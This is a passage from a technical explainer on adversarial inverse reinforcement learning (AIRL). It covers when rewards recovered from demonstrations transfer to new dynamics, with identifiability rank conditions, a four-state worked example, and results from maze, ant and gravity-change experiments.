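where ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) are how often the expert and the learner visit the state. Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.9997, as the maximum-entropy model predicts, and the learner goes left half the time. Both always start in S, so f is already right there, at about 0 for left and −8.1 for right. In L and G, which the expert visits about twice as often, f is 0.69. In R it is −7.4. The learner therefore gets more reward for going left and for being in L and G, and it shifts toward the expert. As it does, the second term shrinks to zero and f settles at the advantage.

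AIRL is also a way to do the maximum-likelihood fit described in the first section. That fit compares the expert's visits with the model's, and finding the model's visits requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. AIRL uses its policy in place of the model. Fu and colleagues show that when the policy is optimal for the current f, a step on the discriminator's classification loss is also a step on the likelihood. They derive this without discounting, and in practice each round only partially updates the policy, so it is only approximately optimal.

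Fu and colleagues also ran into the forgetting problem that Luo and colleagues later measured in GAIL. To reduce it, they trained AIRL's discriminator on samples from the last 20 iterations of the policy instead of just the current one. Forgetting matters more for AIRL than for GAIL because a new policy trained in the target environment starts out behaving badly, and the reward has to distinguish bad behavior from slightly better behavior.

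### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of possible dynamics, if both rewards have the same best policy under every one of those dynamics. They prove in their main theorem that the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if both rewards depend only on the state, the learned reward produces the right policy in the source environment, and the source dynamics satisfy what they call the decomposability condition.

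The source environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

The argument is short when each action has one certain outcome. Two rewards that give the same policy differ by a potential-shaping term:

r′(s) − r(s) = γf(T(s, a)) − f(s),

where f is now just some function of the state. The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side can't either, and f must be the same for every state that s can lead to. Linking extends this equality from one group of states to the next until f is the same everywhere. The difference between the two rewards is then a constant. (With random outcomes, only the average of f over the next states has to agree across actions, and the step to a constant needs more care.)

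The four-state environment fails the condition because only L and R are linked, so a reward of 9 on L cannot be ruled out as an alternative to the true reward. Fu and colleagues suggest meeting the condition by letting the agent stay where it is, provided every state can eventually reach every other. Staying put links each state to the states that follow it. If the agent could wait in L, a reward of 9 there would make it wait forever, so the expert's move to G would rule that reward out.

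Conversely, they also prove that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. The proof uses an environment with a start S and two side states, A and B, from which the agent always returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 for choosing the action toward A and −1 for the action toward B gives the same behavior. If the effects of the two actions are then swapped, an agent trained on the action-based reward keeps choosing the action that used to lead to A, so it always goes to B.

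The argument is simpler for rewards that depend on both the state and the action. "All dynamics" includes an environment where every action in a state has the same outcome. If the true reward depends only on the state, all actions in a state are equally good in that environment, so a learned reward that is higher for one action than another leads to a different policy.

As Fu and colleagues word it, though, the theorem is too broad because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. The true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), computed from the state the agent actually reaches, depends on s′, but by Ng and colleagues' theorem it has the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics. The important restriction is that g must not take the action as an input. Leaving h in the transferred reward would also be harmless in principle, as long as the program computed it from the next states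 reached under the new dynamics.

The result that AIRL recovers g = r + constant requires more assumptions than the first theorem does. The source environment's dynamics must be deterministic, although in a random environment f can still serve as a noisy one-sample estimate of the advantage. The true reward must depend on the state alone, which excludes a penalty for motor effort. Training must also reach the exact optimum, including for actions that the expert almost never takes. In the four-state example, the value of −8.1 for going right depends on a choice that the model expert makes about once in 3,300 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, a learner can tell that going right is bad but can hardly tell how bad.

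### Small random environments

The cleanest experiment in the paper uses environments with 16 states and 4 actions. Fu and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random, started the agent in state 1, and gave a reward of 1 for any action taken from state 0. The problem is small enough that the program can store a separate number for every state and action and solve for the policy exactly instead of learning it by trial and error.

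State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while state-action AIRL recovered a shaped advantage. Each learned reward was then used to compute the best policy under new, randomly drawn transition probabilities. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

This result matches the theory and goes slightly beyond it, because the transitions were random and the recovery proof covers only deterministic ones. The comparison is well controlled because only the inputs to g differed. Both rewards came from the same algorithm and source environment, both explained the expert, and the new policies had the same opportunity to adapt. However, random transitions are a favorable setting. Almost any state is likely to lead to almost any other, so the states should all be linked, and the learner sees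 nearly the whole environment.

### Imitation in the original environment

Apart from the transfer tests, Fu and colleagues measured how well AIRL imitates when the environment stays the same. They gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations on four simulated control tasks. They trained the expert with TRPO on the true reward, which they hid from the learners, and averaged the scores over five runs. They compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, their implementation of Finn and colleagues' proposal, which uses a discriminator over whole trajectories.

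| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

GAIL and state-action AIRL perform about equally, with each ahead on two tasks and both close to the expert. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief that inferring a reward is less efficient than imitating directly. Inferring a reward also gave no clear benefit here, which fits the theory, since both methods try to match the expert's visits when the environment is unchanged.

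The state-only version of AIRL, which is the one that can transfer in theory, did worse than the state-action version on all four tasks, though only slightly on Swimmer and Pendulum. On Half-Cheetah it reached only about half of the expert's score, possibly because part of the true reward on that task depends on the action, which a state-only g can't express. The paper doesn't investigate the cause. Any comparison between AIRL and GAIL therefore depends on which version of AIRL was used.

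### The moved wall and the disabled ant

To test transfer on larger problems, Fu and colleagues used the two tasks from the first section: a maze where a point must reach a goal after the wall has moved, and an ant robot that must run forward without the use of its front legs.

They inferred rewards in the source environment with AIRL and GAN-GCL, each in a state-only and a state-action version, then trained a new policy in the target environment on each reward. The table compares these policies with GAIL's frozen policy and the oracle. The scores are means over five runs.

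| What moved to the target | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, frozen | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Oracle (true reward) | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL performs almost as well as the oracle. Fu and colleagues plotted the learned reward and found little sign of shaping, which is why the reward still worked after the wall moved. They report that the state-action rewards, like GAIL's policy, led the agent back along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

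On the disabled ant, only the policy trained on the state-only reward moved forward. The original ant ran sideways, while the disabled ant turned its body and then crawled. Fu and colleagues' project page shows both gaits and describes the new one as crawling backwards. A policy trained on the original ant and then frozen could have produced this gait only by luck, because the expert never demonstrated it. The learned reward captured the goal of moving forward well enough for reinforcement learning to find a new gait.

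AIRL's ant score of 130.3 is less impressive on its own than beside the other rows, since it is about 41 percent of the oracle's 315.5. AIRL closed half of the gap between GAIL's frozen policy and the oracle on the ant, and 98 percent of it in the maze. The numbers don't show why the ant fell short. The learned reward may have been wrong in states that matter for crawling but that the source demonstrations never visited, or it may have been right but harder to learn from than the true reward.

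GAN-GCL's state-only reward failed on both tasks, so removing the action from the inputs is not enough to make a reward transfer to new dynamics. The algorithm also has to learn a good reward, and Fu and colleagues report that GAN-GCL did badly even in the original environments.

The choice of functions for g and h may also have helped AIRL. In the experiments, g was linear and h was a two-layer neural network, so most of the capacity for modeling the source environment was in h, which was discarded. State-action AIRL had the same advantage and still failed, which suggests that it wasn't enough without the state-only restriction.

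### What the transfer comparison leaves out

The gap between AIRL's 130.3 and GAIL's −58.8 combines the effect of the reward with that of AIRL's extra practice in the target environment. State-action AIRL is a better control because its agent also practiced there with a learned reward. It scored −41.4 on the ant and −31.2 in the maze, close to GAIL's frozen policy on both. So practicing with a learned reward was not enough by itself for the agent to adapt. The gap between the two versions of AIRL is the paper's best evidence that the form of the reward matters.

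The table doesn't include behavior cloning, so GAIL's frozen policy represents all methods that copy behavior. This is reasonable in theory, because GAIL and cloning aim at the same policy, and no copy of the source policy could find the new way around the wall. But cloning could fail more or less badly than GAIL. GAIL trains by acting in the source environment, so its policy may recover from a stumble more easily than a clone that has seen only the expert's recordings, or it may depend more heavily on the legs it trained with.

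The comparison also lacks a result for AIRL's own source policy. AIRL learns a policy along with the reward, and running that policy unchanged in the target environment would have shown how much retraining added for the same algorithm and demonstrations. If that policy had scored about −59 on the ant, the gain from −59 to 130 would clearly come from the reward and the retraining together. Without that result, some of the difference could come from how the GAIL and AIRL policies happened to behave in the source environment.

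The paper also doesn't retrain in the target environment on GAIL's discriminator or on a constant reward, the two checks suggested in the previous section. The table gives no spread across the five runs. That probably matters little for the gap between −8.82 and −31.2 in the maze. On the ant, however, a mean of 130.3 could come from five similar runs, or from two that almost matched the oracle and three in which the ant barely moved.

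## When do demonstrations fix a reward that transfers?

AIRL is guaranteed to recover a reward that works under any dynamics only if every state in the source environment is linked to every other. The four-state environment doesn't meet this condition, so AIRL could return the reward of 9 for each visit to L instead of the true reward of 1 per step in G.

Swapping the exits of S doesn't separate the two rewards, since an agent retrained on either one goes right and reaches the goal.

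Under a different change, the exits of S stay the same, but a path opens from R to G and the way out of L closes, so an agent that enters L stays there. The best policy goes right, through R, and earns 8.1. An agent trained on the reward for L goes left and collects 9 at every step, for a total of 81 on that reward and 0 on the true one. The table gives the best first move under each of the three tied rewards.

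| Reward | Source | Exits swapped | L closed, R opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in G (true) | left | right | right |
| 9 per visit to L | left | right | left |
| 8.1 for going left in S | left | left | left |

A reward can therefore work in one changed environment and fail in another. State-only AIRL's near-oracle score in the maze with the moved wall shows that its reward suited that maze, but other changes to the maze might have exposed an error in the reward.

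### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assume an expert that maximizes its return plus an entropy bonus with weight λ, and they suppose that the learner knows the expert's policy and the dynamics perfectly. Pick any function v that gives each state a number. Exactly one reward then produces the expert's policy and has v as its value function:

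r(s, a) = λ log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The demonstrations supply the first term. The other two are potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states, and the demonstrations contain no information about v. An expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or because it leads to states with high value, and the choice looks the same either way.

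We can reach the same answer by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward is a list of nk numbers. The policy gives n(k − 1) independent constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n degrees of freedom remain. In the random environments with 16 states and 4 actions that Fu and colleagues used, the expert's exact policy gives 48 constraints on 64 numbers, which leaves 16 degrees of freedom.

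Any algorithm that returns a single reward must fix v by some assumption, stated or not. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect treat v as constant, which is equivalent to assuming a myopic expert. The reward is then λ log π_E, and maximum-entropy optimization of it returns the cloned policy.

AIRL's assumption is that the reward doesn't depend on the action. If two actions in a state carry the same reward, any difference in how often the expert picks them must come from where they lead:

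γ Σ (T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b)) v(s′) = λ (log π_E(a | s) − log π_E(b | s)).

Each state and pair of actions gives one such equation. Together, the equations determine v up to a constant when the matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that carry independent information. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) state the condition in this form in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and credit it to Cao and colleagues.

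The four-state environment needs rank 3 but has rank 1. The agent's only choice is at S, which shows that v(L) exceeds v(R) by 9 but leaves v(S) and v(G) undetermined. The formula gives the true reward if v(G) = 10 but the reward for L if v(G) = 0. Letting the agent stay put in every state, as Fu and colleagues suggested, would raise the rank to 3.

### A rank condition that averages over actions

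Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL's linked-states condition is too weak when outcomes are random. Their counterexample has three states, here called A, B and C. The agent can never leave A or C. From B, it moves to A, stays in B or moves to C, each with probability 1/3. B leads to all three states, so all three are linked. If every action in B gives these odds, the agent cannot influence whether it ends up in A or C, so no number of demonstrations can show which one the expert prefers.

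They replace the linked-states condition with rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities, averaged over the expert's actions, and I is the identity matrix. In the counterexample the rank is 1 rather than the required 2, so the condition correctly excludes that environment.

The condition admits other environments that are just as bad. Suppose that from A, B or C, the agent moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3, whatever it does. P − I now has rank 2, so the condition holds. But the agent's actions still change nothing, so every reward explains the expert. The condition misses this because it averages over actions, while an expert reveals its preferences only where its choice of action changes where it is likely to go. Cao and colleagues' matrix of differences has rank 0 in this environment and correctly excludes it.

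Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test their condition in practice, since the dynamics of a real environment are unknown, but they consider it easy to satisfy. They note that the rank of P − I can't exceed |S| − 1, and argue that real data are so noisy and irregular that an exact linear relationship, which would lower the rank, is unlikely. This is weak reassurance, because noise in the data raises the rank of an estimated matrix without giving the expert's choices any more influence over the outcome.

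### Demonstrations from more than one environment

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is strong, and Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations from a second environment can replace it. They consider two experts who have the same reward, which may depend on the action, but act under different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown value function. Since the two formulas must agree for every state and action, they form a system of linear equations for the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

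Two environments differ enough when they meet a condition that Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same shaped reward, because the experts in both environments would then behave the same under either reward. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a computable test. They stack the two environments' transition matrices into one, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when that matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

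The four-state example is small enough to do by hand. A reward there has five numbers: one for each action in S and one each for L, G and R. The expert makes one choice, so each environment reveals a single number, the amount by which going left beats going right:

- Source: r(left) − r(right) + 0.9 r(L) + 8.1 r(G) − 9 r(R)
- Exits swapped: r(left) − r(right) − 0.9 r(L) − 8.1 r(G) + 9 r(R)
- L closed, R opened: r(left) − r(right) + 9 r(L) − 8.1 r(G) − 0.9 r(R)

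Under the true reward these come to 8.1, −8.1 and −8.1. The reward for going left gives 8.1 in all three environments, so demonstrations from the swapped environment rule it out. The reward for L gives 8.1, −8.1 and 81, so it still works in the swapped environment and fails only in the third. Demonstrations from all three determine the reward except for a constant added to every reward and the reward for being in S. Neither matters unless a new environment lets the agent return to S or ends some episodes early.

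Two environments aren't enough here because the agent has so few choices. Two are often enough in richer environments. Rolland and colleagues drew transition probabilities at random for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank condition held in all 100 draws. It also held in a 100-cell grid where moves went astray 20 percent of the time for one expert and 40 percent for the other. In that grid, the algorithm recovered an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

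Demonstrations from experts in the same environment can also identify the reward if the experts have different discount factors. This requires the same condition on action differences as identifying a state-only reward from one expert. The four-state environment again fails this condition, but the grid meets it.

### Transfer without full identification

In some environments, demonstrations can never fully identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, which change on their own, such as the weather or a stock price. Suppose the expert receives a bonus whenever the wind blows from the north. The expert can't influence the wind, so the bonus never changes its behavior, and demonstrations can't reveal the bonus, no matter how many environments with different winds they come from.

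This ambiguity doesn't necessarily prevent transfer, because an agent in a new environment can't influence the wind either. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward consistent with two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when a third expert there would add no new information about the reward. This condition is weaker than recovering the reward, and it applies only to that third environment.

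They tested it on a 400-state grid where the wind pushes the agent one extra step. None of the numbers of experts they tried was enough to identify the reward. But after four experts, each with a different wind distribution, adding more made no difference. A policy trained on the recovered reward then matched the true optimum under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

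Their second example is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. With 400 states, identification needs a rank of 799, but the two environments gave 552. Even so, the test guaranteed transfer to a firm whose productivity shocks were fifteen times as large as in the more volatile of the two source environments. The size of a change in the dynamics is thus a poor guide to whether a reward will transfer, since in the four-state example, closing one path and opening another is enough to make the reward for L fail.

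### How different is different enough?

These rank conditions assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly. If it has only estimates, a small error in the policy can distort the reward. Cao and colleagues warn that the size of the distortion depends on how well conditioned the system of equations is, meaning how far it is from losing rank. Two nearly identical environments can therefore satisfy the rank conditions and still give a useless reward.

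Rolland and colleagues give a margin for the case where the learner has estimated the dynamics. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true environments pass the test when the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix exceeds ε √(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. Singular values measure how close a matrix is to losing rank. The margin uses the second-smallest because the free constant makes the smallest always zero in exact arithmetic. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the second-smallest must exceed about 2.5ε. Meeting this margin guarantees identifiability, but it doesn't determine how accurate the recovered reward will be.

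Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a reward as a point in a space with one axis for each reward value. Under given dynamics, moving the point changes the expert's behavior only in some directions, which they call the identifiable subspace. The other directions come from shaping and from states the agent can't reach. Citing Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), they report that a reward recovered from one environment transfers only to dynamics whose identifiable subspace overlaps sufficiently with the original one.

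Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two dynamics with principal angles, a standard way to compare subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the subspaces contain the reward directions that each dynamics leaves undetermined, an angle of zero means they share a direction that neither environment determines. The first angle is then always zero, because neither environment determines a constant added to the reward. The later angles show how well the second environment determines what the first does not.

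Two environments can pass a rank test and still leave a large error in the reward if the directions they fix are separated by a small angle. Suppose only two directions of the reward matter, and one environment fixes its direction perfectly while the other has an error of ε. If the directions are at right angles, the reward is off by ε. If they are 10 degrees apart, it can be off by about 6ε, and at 1 degree by about 57ε.

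In the four-state example, each environment reveals one direction, given by the weights in its sum. The directions for the source and the swapped environment are only about 13 degrees apart, ignoring sign, because both experts mostly compare the same two futures, L and G against R. An observer therefore learns little more from the swapped environment than from the source, even though the right move reverses. The direction for the environment with L closed is more than 70 degrees from the source's.

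### Errors on the way to a new policy

Even a correctly chosen reward has errors when it is transferred to the target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how those errors spread when the learner has expert recordings from the source and non-expert transitions from the target, but can't practice in either environment. Mistakes about the target's transitions and about the reward then both affect the estimated value of each action in the target.

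The reward error has two parts. One comes from estimating the source dynamics with limited data, and no method avoids it. The other is the misfit that remains after the learner solves for the reward. A modular procedure that infers the reward, freezes it and then plans in the target carries that misfit into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve for the reward and the plan together, which cancels the misfit to first order. They add that the joint approach is not guaranteed to do better on every finite dataset, since the joint problem is larger.

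They compared the procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in how patients respond, the discount factor and the weight on randomness. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and little randomness in the target policy, solving jointly cut the squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7. But the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable return, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A third variant estimated the reward much less accurately than the modular procedure, with a squared error of 18.6 against 5.6, yet its regret was also 0.168. The accuracy of the reward therefore predicted the policy's performance poorly, at least in this simulator. The experiment didn't include a cloned policy, so it doesn't show what transferring the reward gained over copying the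 expert.

Hao and colleagues also fix the reward by assumption instead of trying to resolve its ambiguity. Their assumption, called an anchor, specifies the average reward of some reference behavior in each state. In the sepsis experiment, the reference was giving no treatment. If someone knows the true reward of one action in every state, this determines v and recovers the whole reward. But if we wrongly assume in the four-state example that the expert's usual action always earns 0, the recovered reward is the advantage, which sends a retrained agent into the dead end after the exits swap, however much data the learner has.

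### Averaging the rewards that fit

Without a second environment or a trustworthy anchor, the learner has to act on a whole set of candidate rewards. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that these rewards can lead to different policies in a new environment, citing Skalse and colleagues' 2022 paper on partial identifiability. Most algorithms pick one reward from the set more or less arbitrarily. Choosing the policy whose worst case over the set is least bad can be overly cautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the policy that does best on average over the set, and show that planning with the average reward produces it.

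Averaging over rewards requires choosing how to weight them. If every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, some policies are more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the value and advantage functions, which gives every policy equal weight in the source environment, though not necessarily in the target.

For an expert that always acts optimally, the average reward in each state the expert visited is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other actions. In states missing from the recordings, the algorithm gives every action 1/|A|. For a maximum-entropy expert, the average is log π_E(a | s), which Fu and colleagues had rejected as a reward because it is entangled with the source environment.

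Suppose each state in the four-state example has two actions, left and right, whose effects differ only in S, and the expert always chooses left. After the exits swap, going left earns 1 and then 0.5 per step in R, for a total of 5.5. Going right earns 0 and then 1 per step in L and G, for a total of 9, so the agent goes right and reaches the goal. If instead L closes and R opens, going left earns 10 and going right about 8.6, so the agent goes left and stays in L. The average reward favors states where the agent can repeat what the expert did, whether or not those states contain the goal.

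Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. On a 10 × 10 grid, they reversed the effect of the four arrow actions in the target and compared their policy with one whose occupancy in the target was as close as possible to the expert's in the source. The comparison policy was therefore imitation adapted to the target, not a clone carried over unchanged. The two policies were similar. Both tried to replay the expert's actions, but the occupancy-matching policy gave more weight to states the expert visited often, while theirs treated all visited states alike. The simulations compared behavior rather than scores on a true reward, so they can't show which policy better served the expert's goal. They do suggest that inferring a reward adds little to imitation when only demonstrations from one environment narrow the choice of reward.

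### When the assumptions are wrong

Restricting the learner to state-only rewards narrows the choice of rewards, but it fails when the expert cares about the actions themselves. Suppose that going right in S gives the expert a reward of −20, perhaps because it strains a motor. In the source, the return for going left is now 28.1 higher than for going right. A state-only reward can't include the penalty for going right, but it can reproduce this gap by giving about 3.5 per step in G instead of 1. After the exits swap, an agent trained on that reward goes right to reach G and has a true return of 8.1 − 20 = −11.9, whereas going left into the dead end would have returned 0.

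Many rewards depend on the action taken. In Rolland and colleagues' model of the firm, the amount invested is both the action and one of the three terms of the reward. They could recover the exact weights because they specified those terms in advance and used two environments. If the terms aren't known, recovering a reward that may depend on actions generally requires more varied demonstrations. One suitable environment can be enough if the reward is assumed not to depend on actions, but that assumption may be wrong.

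The model of the expert also matters. If the expert always acts optimally, we can infer only that each choice was at least as good as the alternatives, not by how much. Lazzati and Metelli note that the rewards consistent with the demonstrations then vary in |S||A| dimensions, compared with |S| under maximum entropy. With 16 states and 4 actions, that is 64 dimensions instead of 16. Maximum entropy narrows the rewards further only because it assumes that how often the expert chooses a worse action reflects how much worse that action is.

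Changing the assumption about how the expert chooses actions changes the inferred reward. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, also assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often, but it calculates future value as if every later choice will be perfect. For the same policy and the same v, with both randomness parameters at 1, the two models' rewards in a state differ by the logarithm of the probability of the expert's most frequent choice there. Where the expert splits evenly between two actions, the gap is 0.69 per visit. In a new environment, this gap could make states where the expert was undecided look better or worse than they are.

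A mismatch can also come from the learner's training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues study a case where the expert optimizes its return without an entropy bonus, but AIRL trains its policy with one. They prove that the recovered reward contains an extra term, γα times the expected log-probability of the expert's next action, where α is the weight on the bonus. This term depends on the source policy, so it can mislead an agent when the dynamics change. The term is zero if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so the problem arises only in states where the expert varies its choice.

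Assuming the wrong λ is a milder error. If the other conditions for recovery hold, it scales the whole reward by a constant factor, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Villin and colleagues find that a wrong assumption about the expert's randomness adds an error to their transfer guarantee in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is. A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose an expert passes up a small reward nearby for a larger one far away. A learner that assumes the expert is more impatient than it is will overestimate the distant reward. An agent trained on that estimate may then pursue the distant reward even after a change has made the journey too long to be worthwhile.

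Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyzes in general how far an expert can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. For human demonstrators, no one knows which model is right. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the entropy model. Their results also hold if a different strongly convex function replaces the entropy, but the researchers leave open whether this is flexible enough to describe real behavior.

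## Have later experiments confirmed that recovered rewards transfer?

Fu and colleagues' state-only reward came close to the oracle in the altered maze and reached 41 percent of the oracle's score on the disabled ant. Several researchers who later used AIRL as a baseline for their own methods found that its reward transferred badly. Later studies disagree about the cause, and one suggests that a policy carried over unchanged can do better than a policy retrained on a recovered reward.

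### Does the training algorithm spoil the reward?

According to Zhang and colleagues, three papers found that AIRL's reward transferred poorly: Arnob's *Off-policy adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (2020), Hoshino and colleagues' *OPIRL* (2022) and Xu and colleagues' *Receding horizon inverse reinforcement learning* (2022). Ni and colleagues, in *f-IRL* (2020), mainly criticized AIRL's imitation performance. Their own method learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. Hoshino, Xu and Ni each compared AIRL with a new algorithm of their own, so they had less reason to make AIRL perform as well as it could.

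Fu and colleagues trained AIRL's policy with TRPO, which collects fresh data for every update. Many later researchers switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less new data because it reuses past experience. SAC also adds an entropy bonus to the return. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to this bonus, because of the policy-dependent term described in the previous section.

SAC does improve AIRL's imitation when the environment stays the same. On four simulated robots, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO, and came close to the expert's score. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good policy guarantees a good reward, but their own transfer experiments contradict that.

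They tested five pairs of source and target environments. Three pairs use the point maze:

- from the maze with its passage on the right to the one with its passage on the left, as in Fu and colleagues' test;
- from the maze with its passage on the right to a more complicated maze, PointMaze-Multi;
- from another layout, PointMaze-Double, to PointMaze-Multi.

The other two pairs use the ant, with some of its legs disabled in one target and its legs twice as long in the other. Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and then training a new policy in the target. They also ran a random policy, a cloned policy that they moved to the target without retraining, OPIRL, and an oracle trained with SAC on the true reward. Each method had five training runs.

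Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC did best in all five pairs and came close to the oracle. Both combinations that learned the reward with SAC did poorly. The frozen clone did worse than the PPO-then-SAC combination in every pair. This is one of the few studies to include that comparison, the most direct one between cloning and reward transfer. Zhang and colleagues report the scores only as learning curves, so it is hard to say precisely how much worse the clone did.

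They also checked whether the result depended on when they stopped training the reward. They saved the reward at five random points after it had settled and again at the end, and each version trained a good policy in the target environment. The method also worked when they changed the number of recorded expert steps to 10,000 or a million. These checks matter because adversarial training fluctuates, so a single saved reward could transfer well by luck even if the method were unreliable.

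Retraining with PPO on the same PPO-learned reward worked well only in the simplest maze pair. A new policy can therefore fail in the target because its training algorithm explores too little, even when another algorithm succeeds on the same reward. Fu and colleagues retrained with TRPO, and limited exploration may partly explain their ant's score of 41 percent. A low score after transfer is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward is wrong.

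There is reason to doubt that the entropy bonus fully explains the difference. The theorem assumes an expert without a bonus, but the expert in Zhang and colleagues' imitation experiments was a SAC agent, which has one. A learner with a matching bonus would model such an expert better.

AIRL's training reward, f − log π, contains an entropy bonus whichever algorithm trains the policy. SAC adds its own, so the policy receives two. The extra bonus makes the policy more random than the expert, so they never visit states equally often, and the discriminator keeps correcting for the mismatch. Counting entropy twice could also spoil the reward.

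The remaining doubt is about which reward they transferred to the target. The theorem is about the state-only function g, but the paper's pseudocode transfers log D − log(1 − D), where D includes the source policy. If the code does the same, the new policy gets a bonus for actions that the source policy rarely took. In the four-state example with the exits swapped, going right would earn 8.1 and going left −8.1, so the agent would choose correctly. With the exits unchanged, both actions would earn 0. Because this reward favors departing from the old behavior where that behavior has stopped working, a good score with it wouldn't show that g captures the goal.

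A natural compromise is an algorithm that reuses data but has no entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, in the original maze, and its scores varied widely over ten runs. They attribute this to its deterministic policy, whose behavior early in training overlaps so little with the expert's that the discriminator provides almost no gradient.

### What happens when gravity changes?

The entropy bonus can't explain the failures that Luo and colleagues found, because they used PPO both to learn the reward and to retrain on it. They used four robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, with eight expert demonstrations each under normal gravity. For the target environment, they drew 20 gravity values between −18.0 and −5.3, about half to almost twice Earth's gravity. They picked one at random for each episode, so the new policy had to cope with a range of conditions.

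AIRL imitated the expert well in the source environments, but problems arose when Luo and colleagues reused its rewards. In the source environments, its state-only version scored 4,245 on HalfCheetah, against the expert's 3,930, and came within about 10 percent of the expert on Hopper and Ant. It fell well short only on Walker, scoring 2,150 against 3,272.

They measured how good a learned reward is by its *reward consistency*. They trained a policy on the learned reward and, after each update, checked whether the policy's score had risen or fallen under that reward and under the true one. The consistency is the share of updates on which the two scores moved in the same direction. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

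Their own method, DARL, changes GAIL in two ways. It averages saved discriminators, as described earlier, and it adds a step that is meant to keep shaping out of the reward. A reward that depends on the state and the action can include shaping only if the network can infer the next state from them. DARL therefore compresses the state and the action separately before passing them to the discriminator, and trains the compression so that another network can't predict the next state from the result. Unlike state-only AIRL, DARL can still learn a reward that depends on the action.

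The table shows consistency under changed gravity. VAIL is a variant of GAIL that limits how much information passes through the discriminator. "GAIL, all data" trains the discriminator on everything the policy has done.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL | GAIL, all data | VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
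| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

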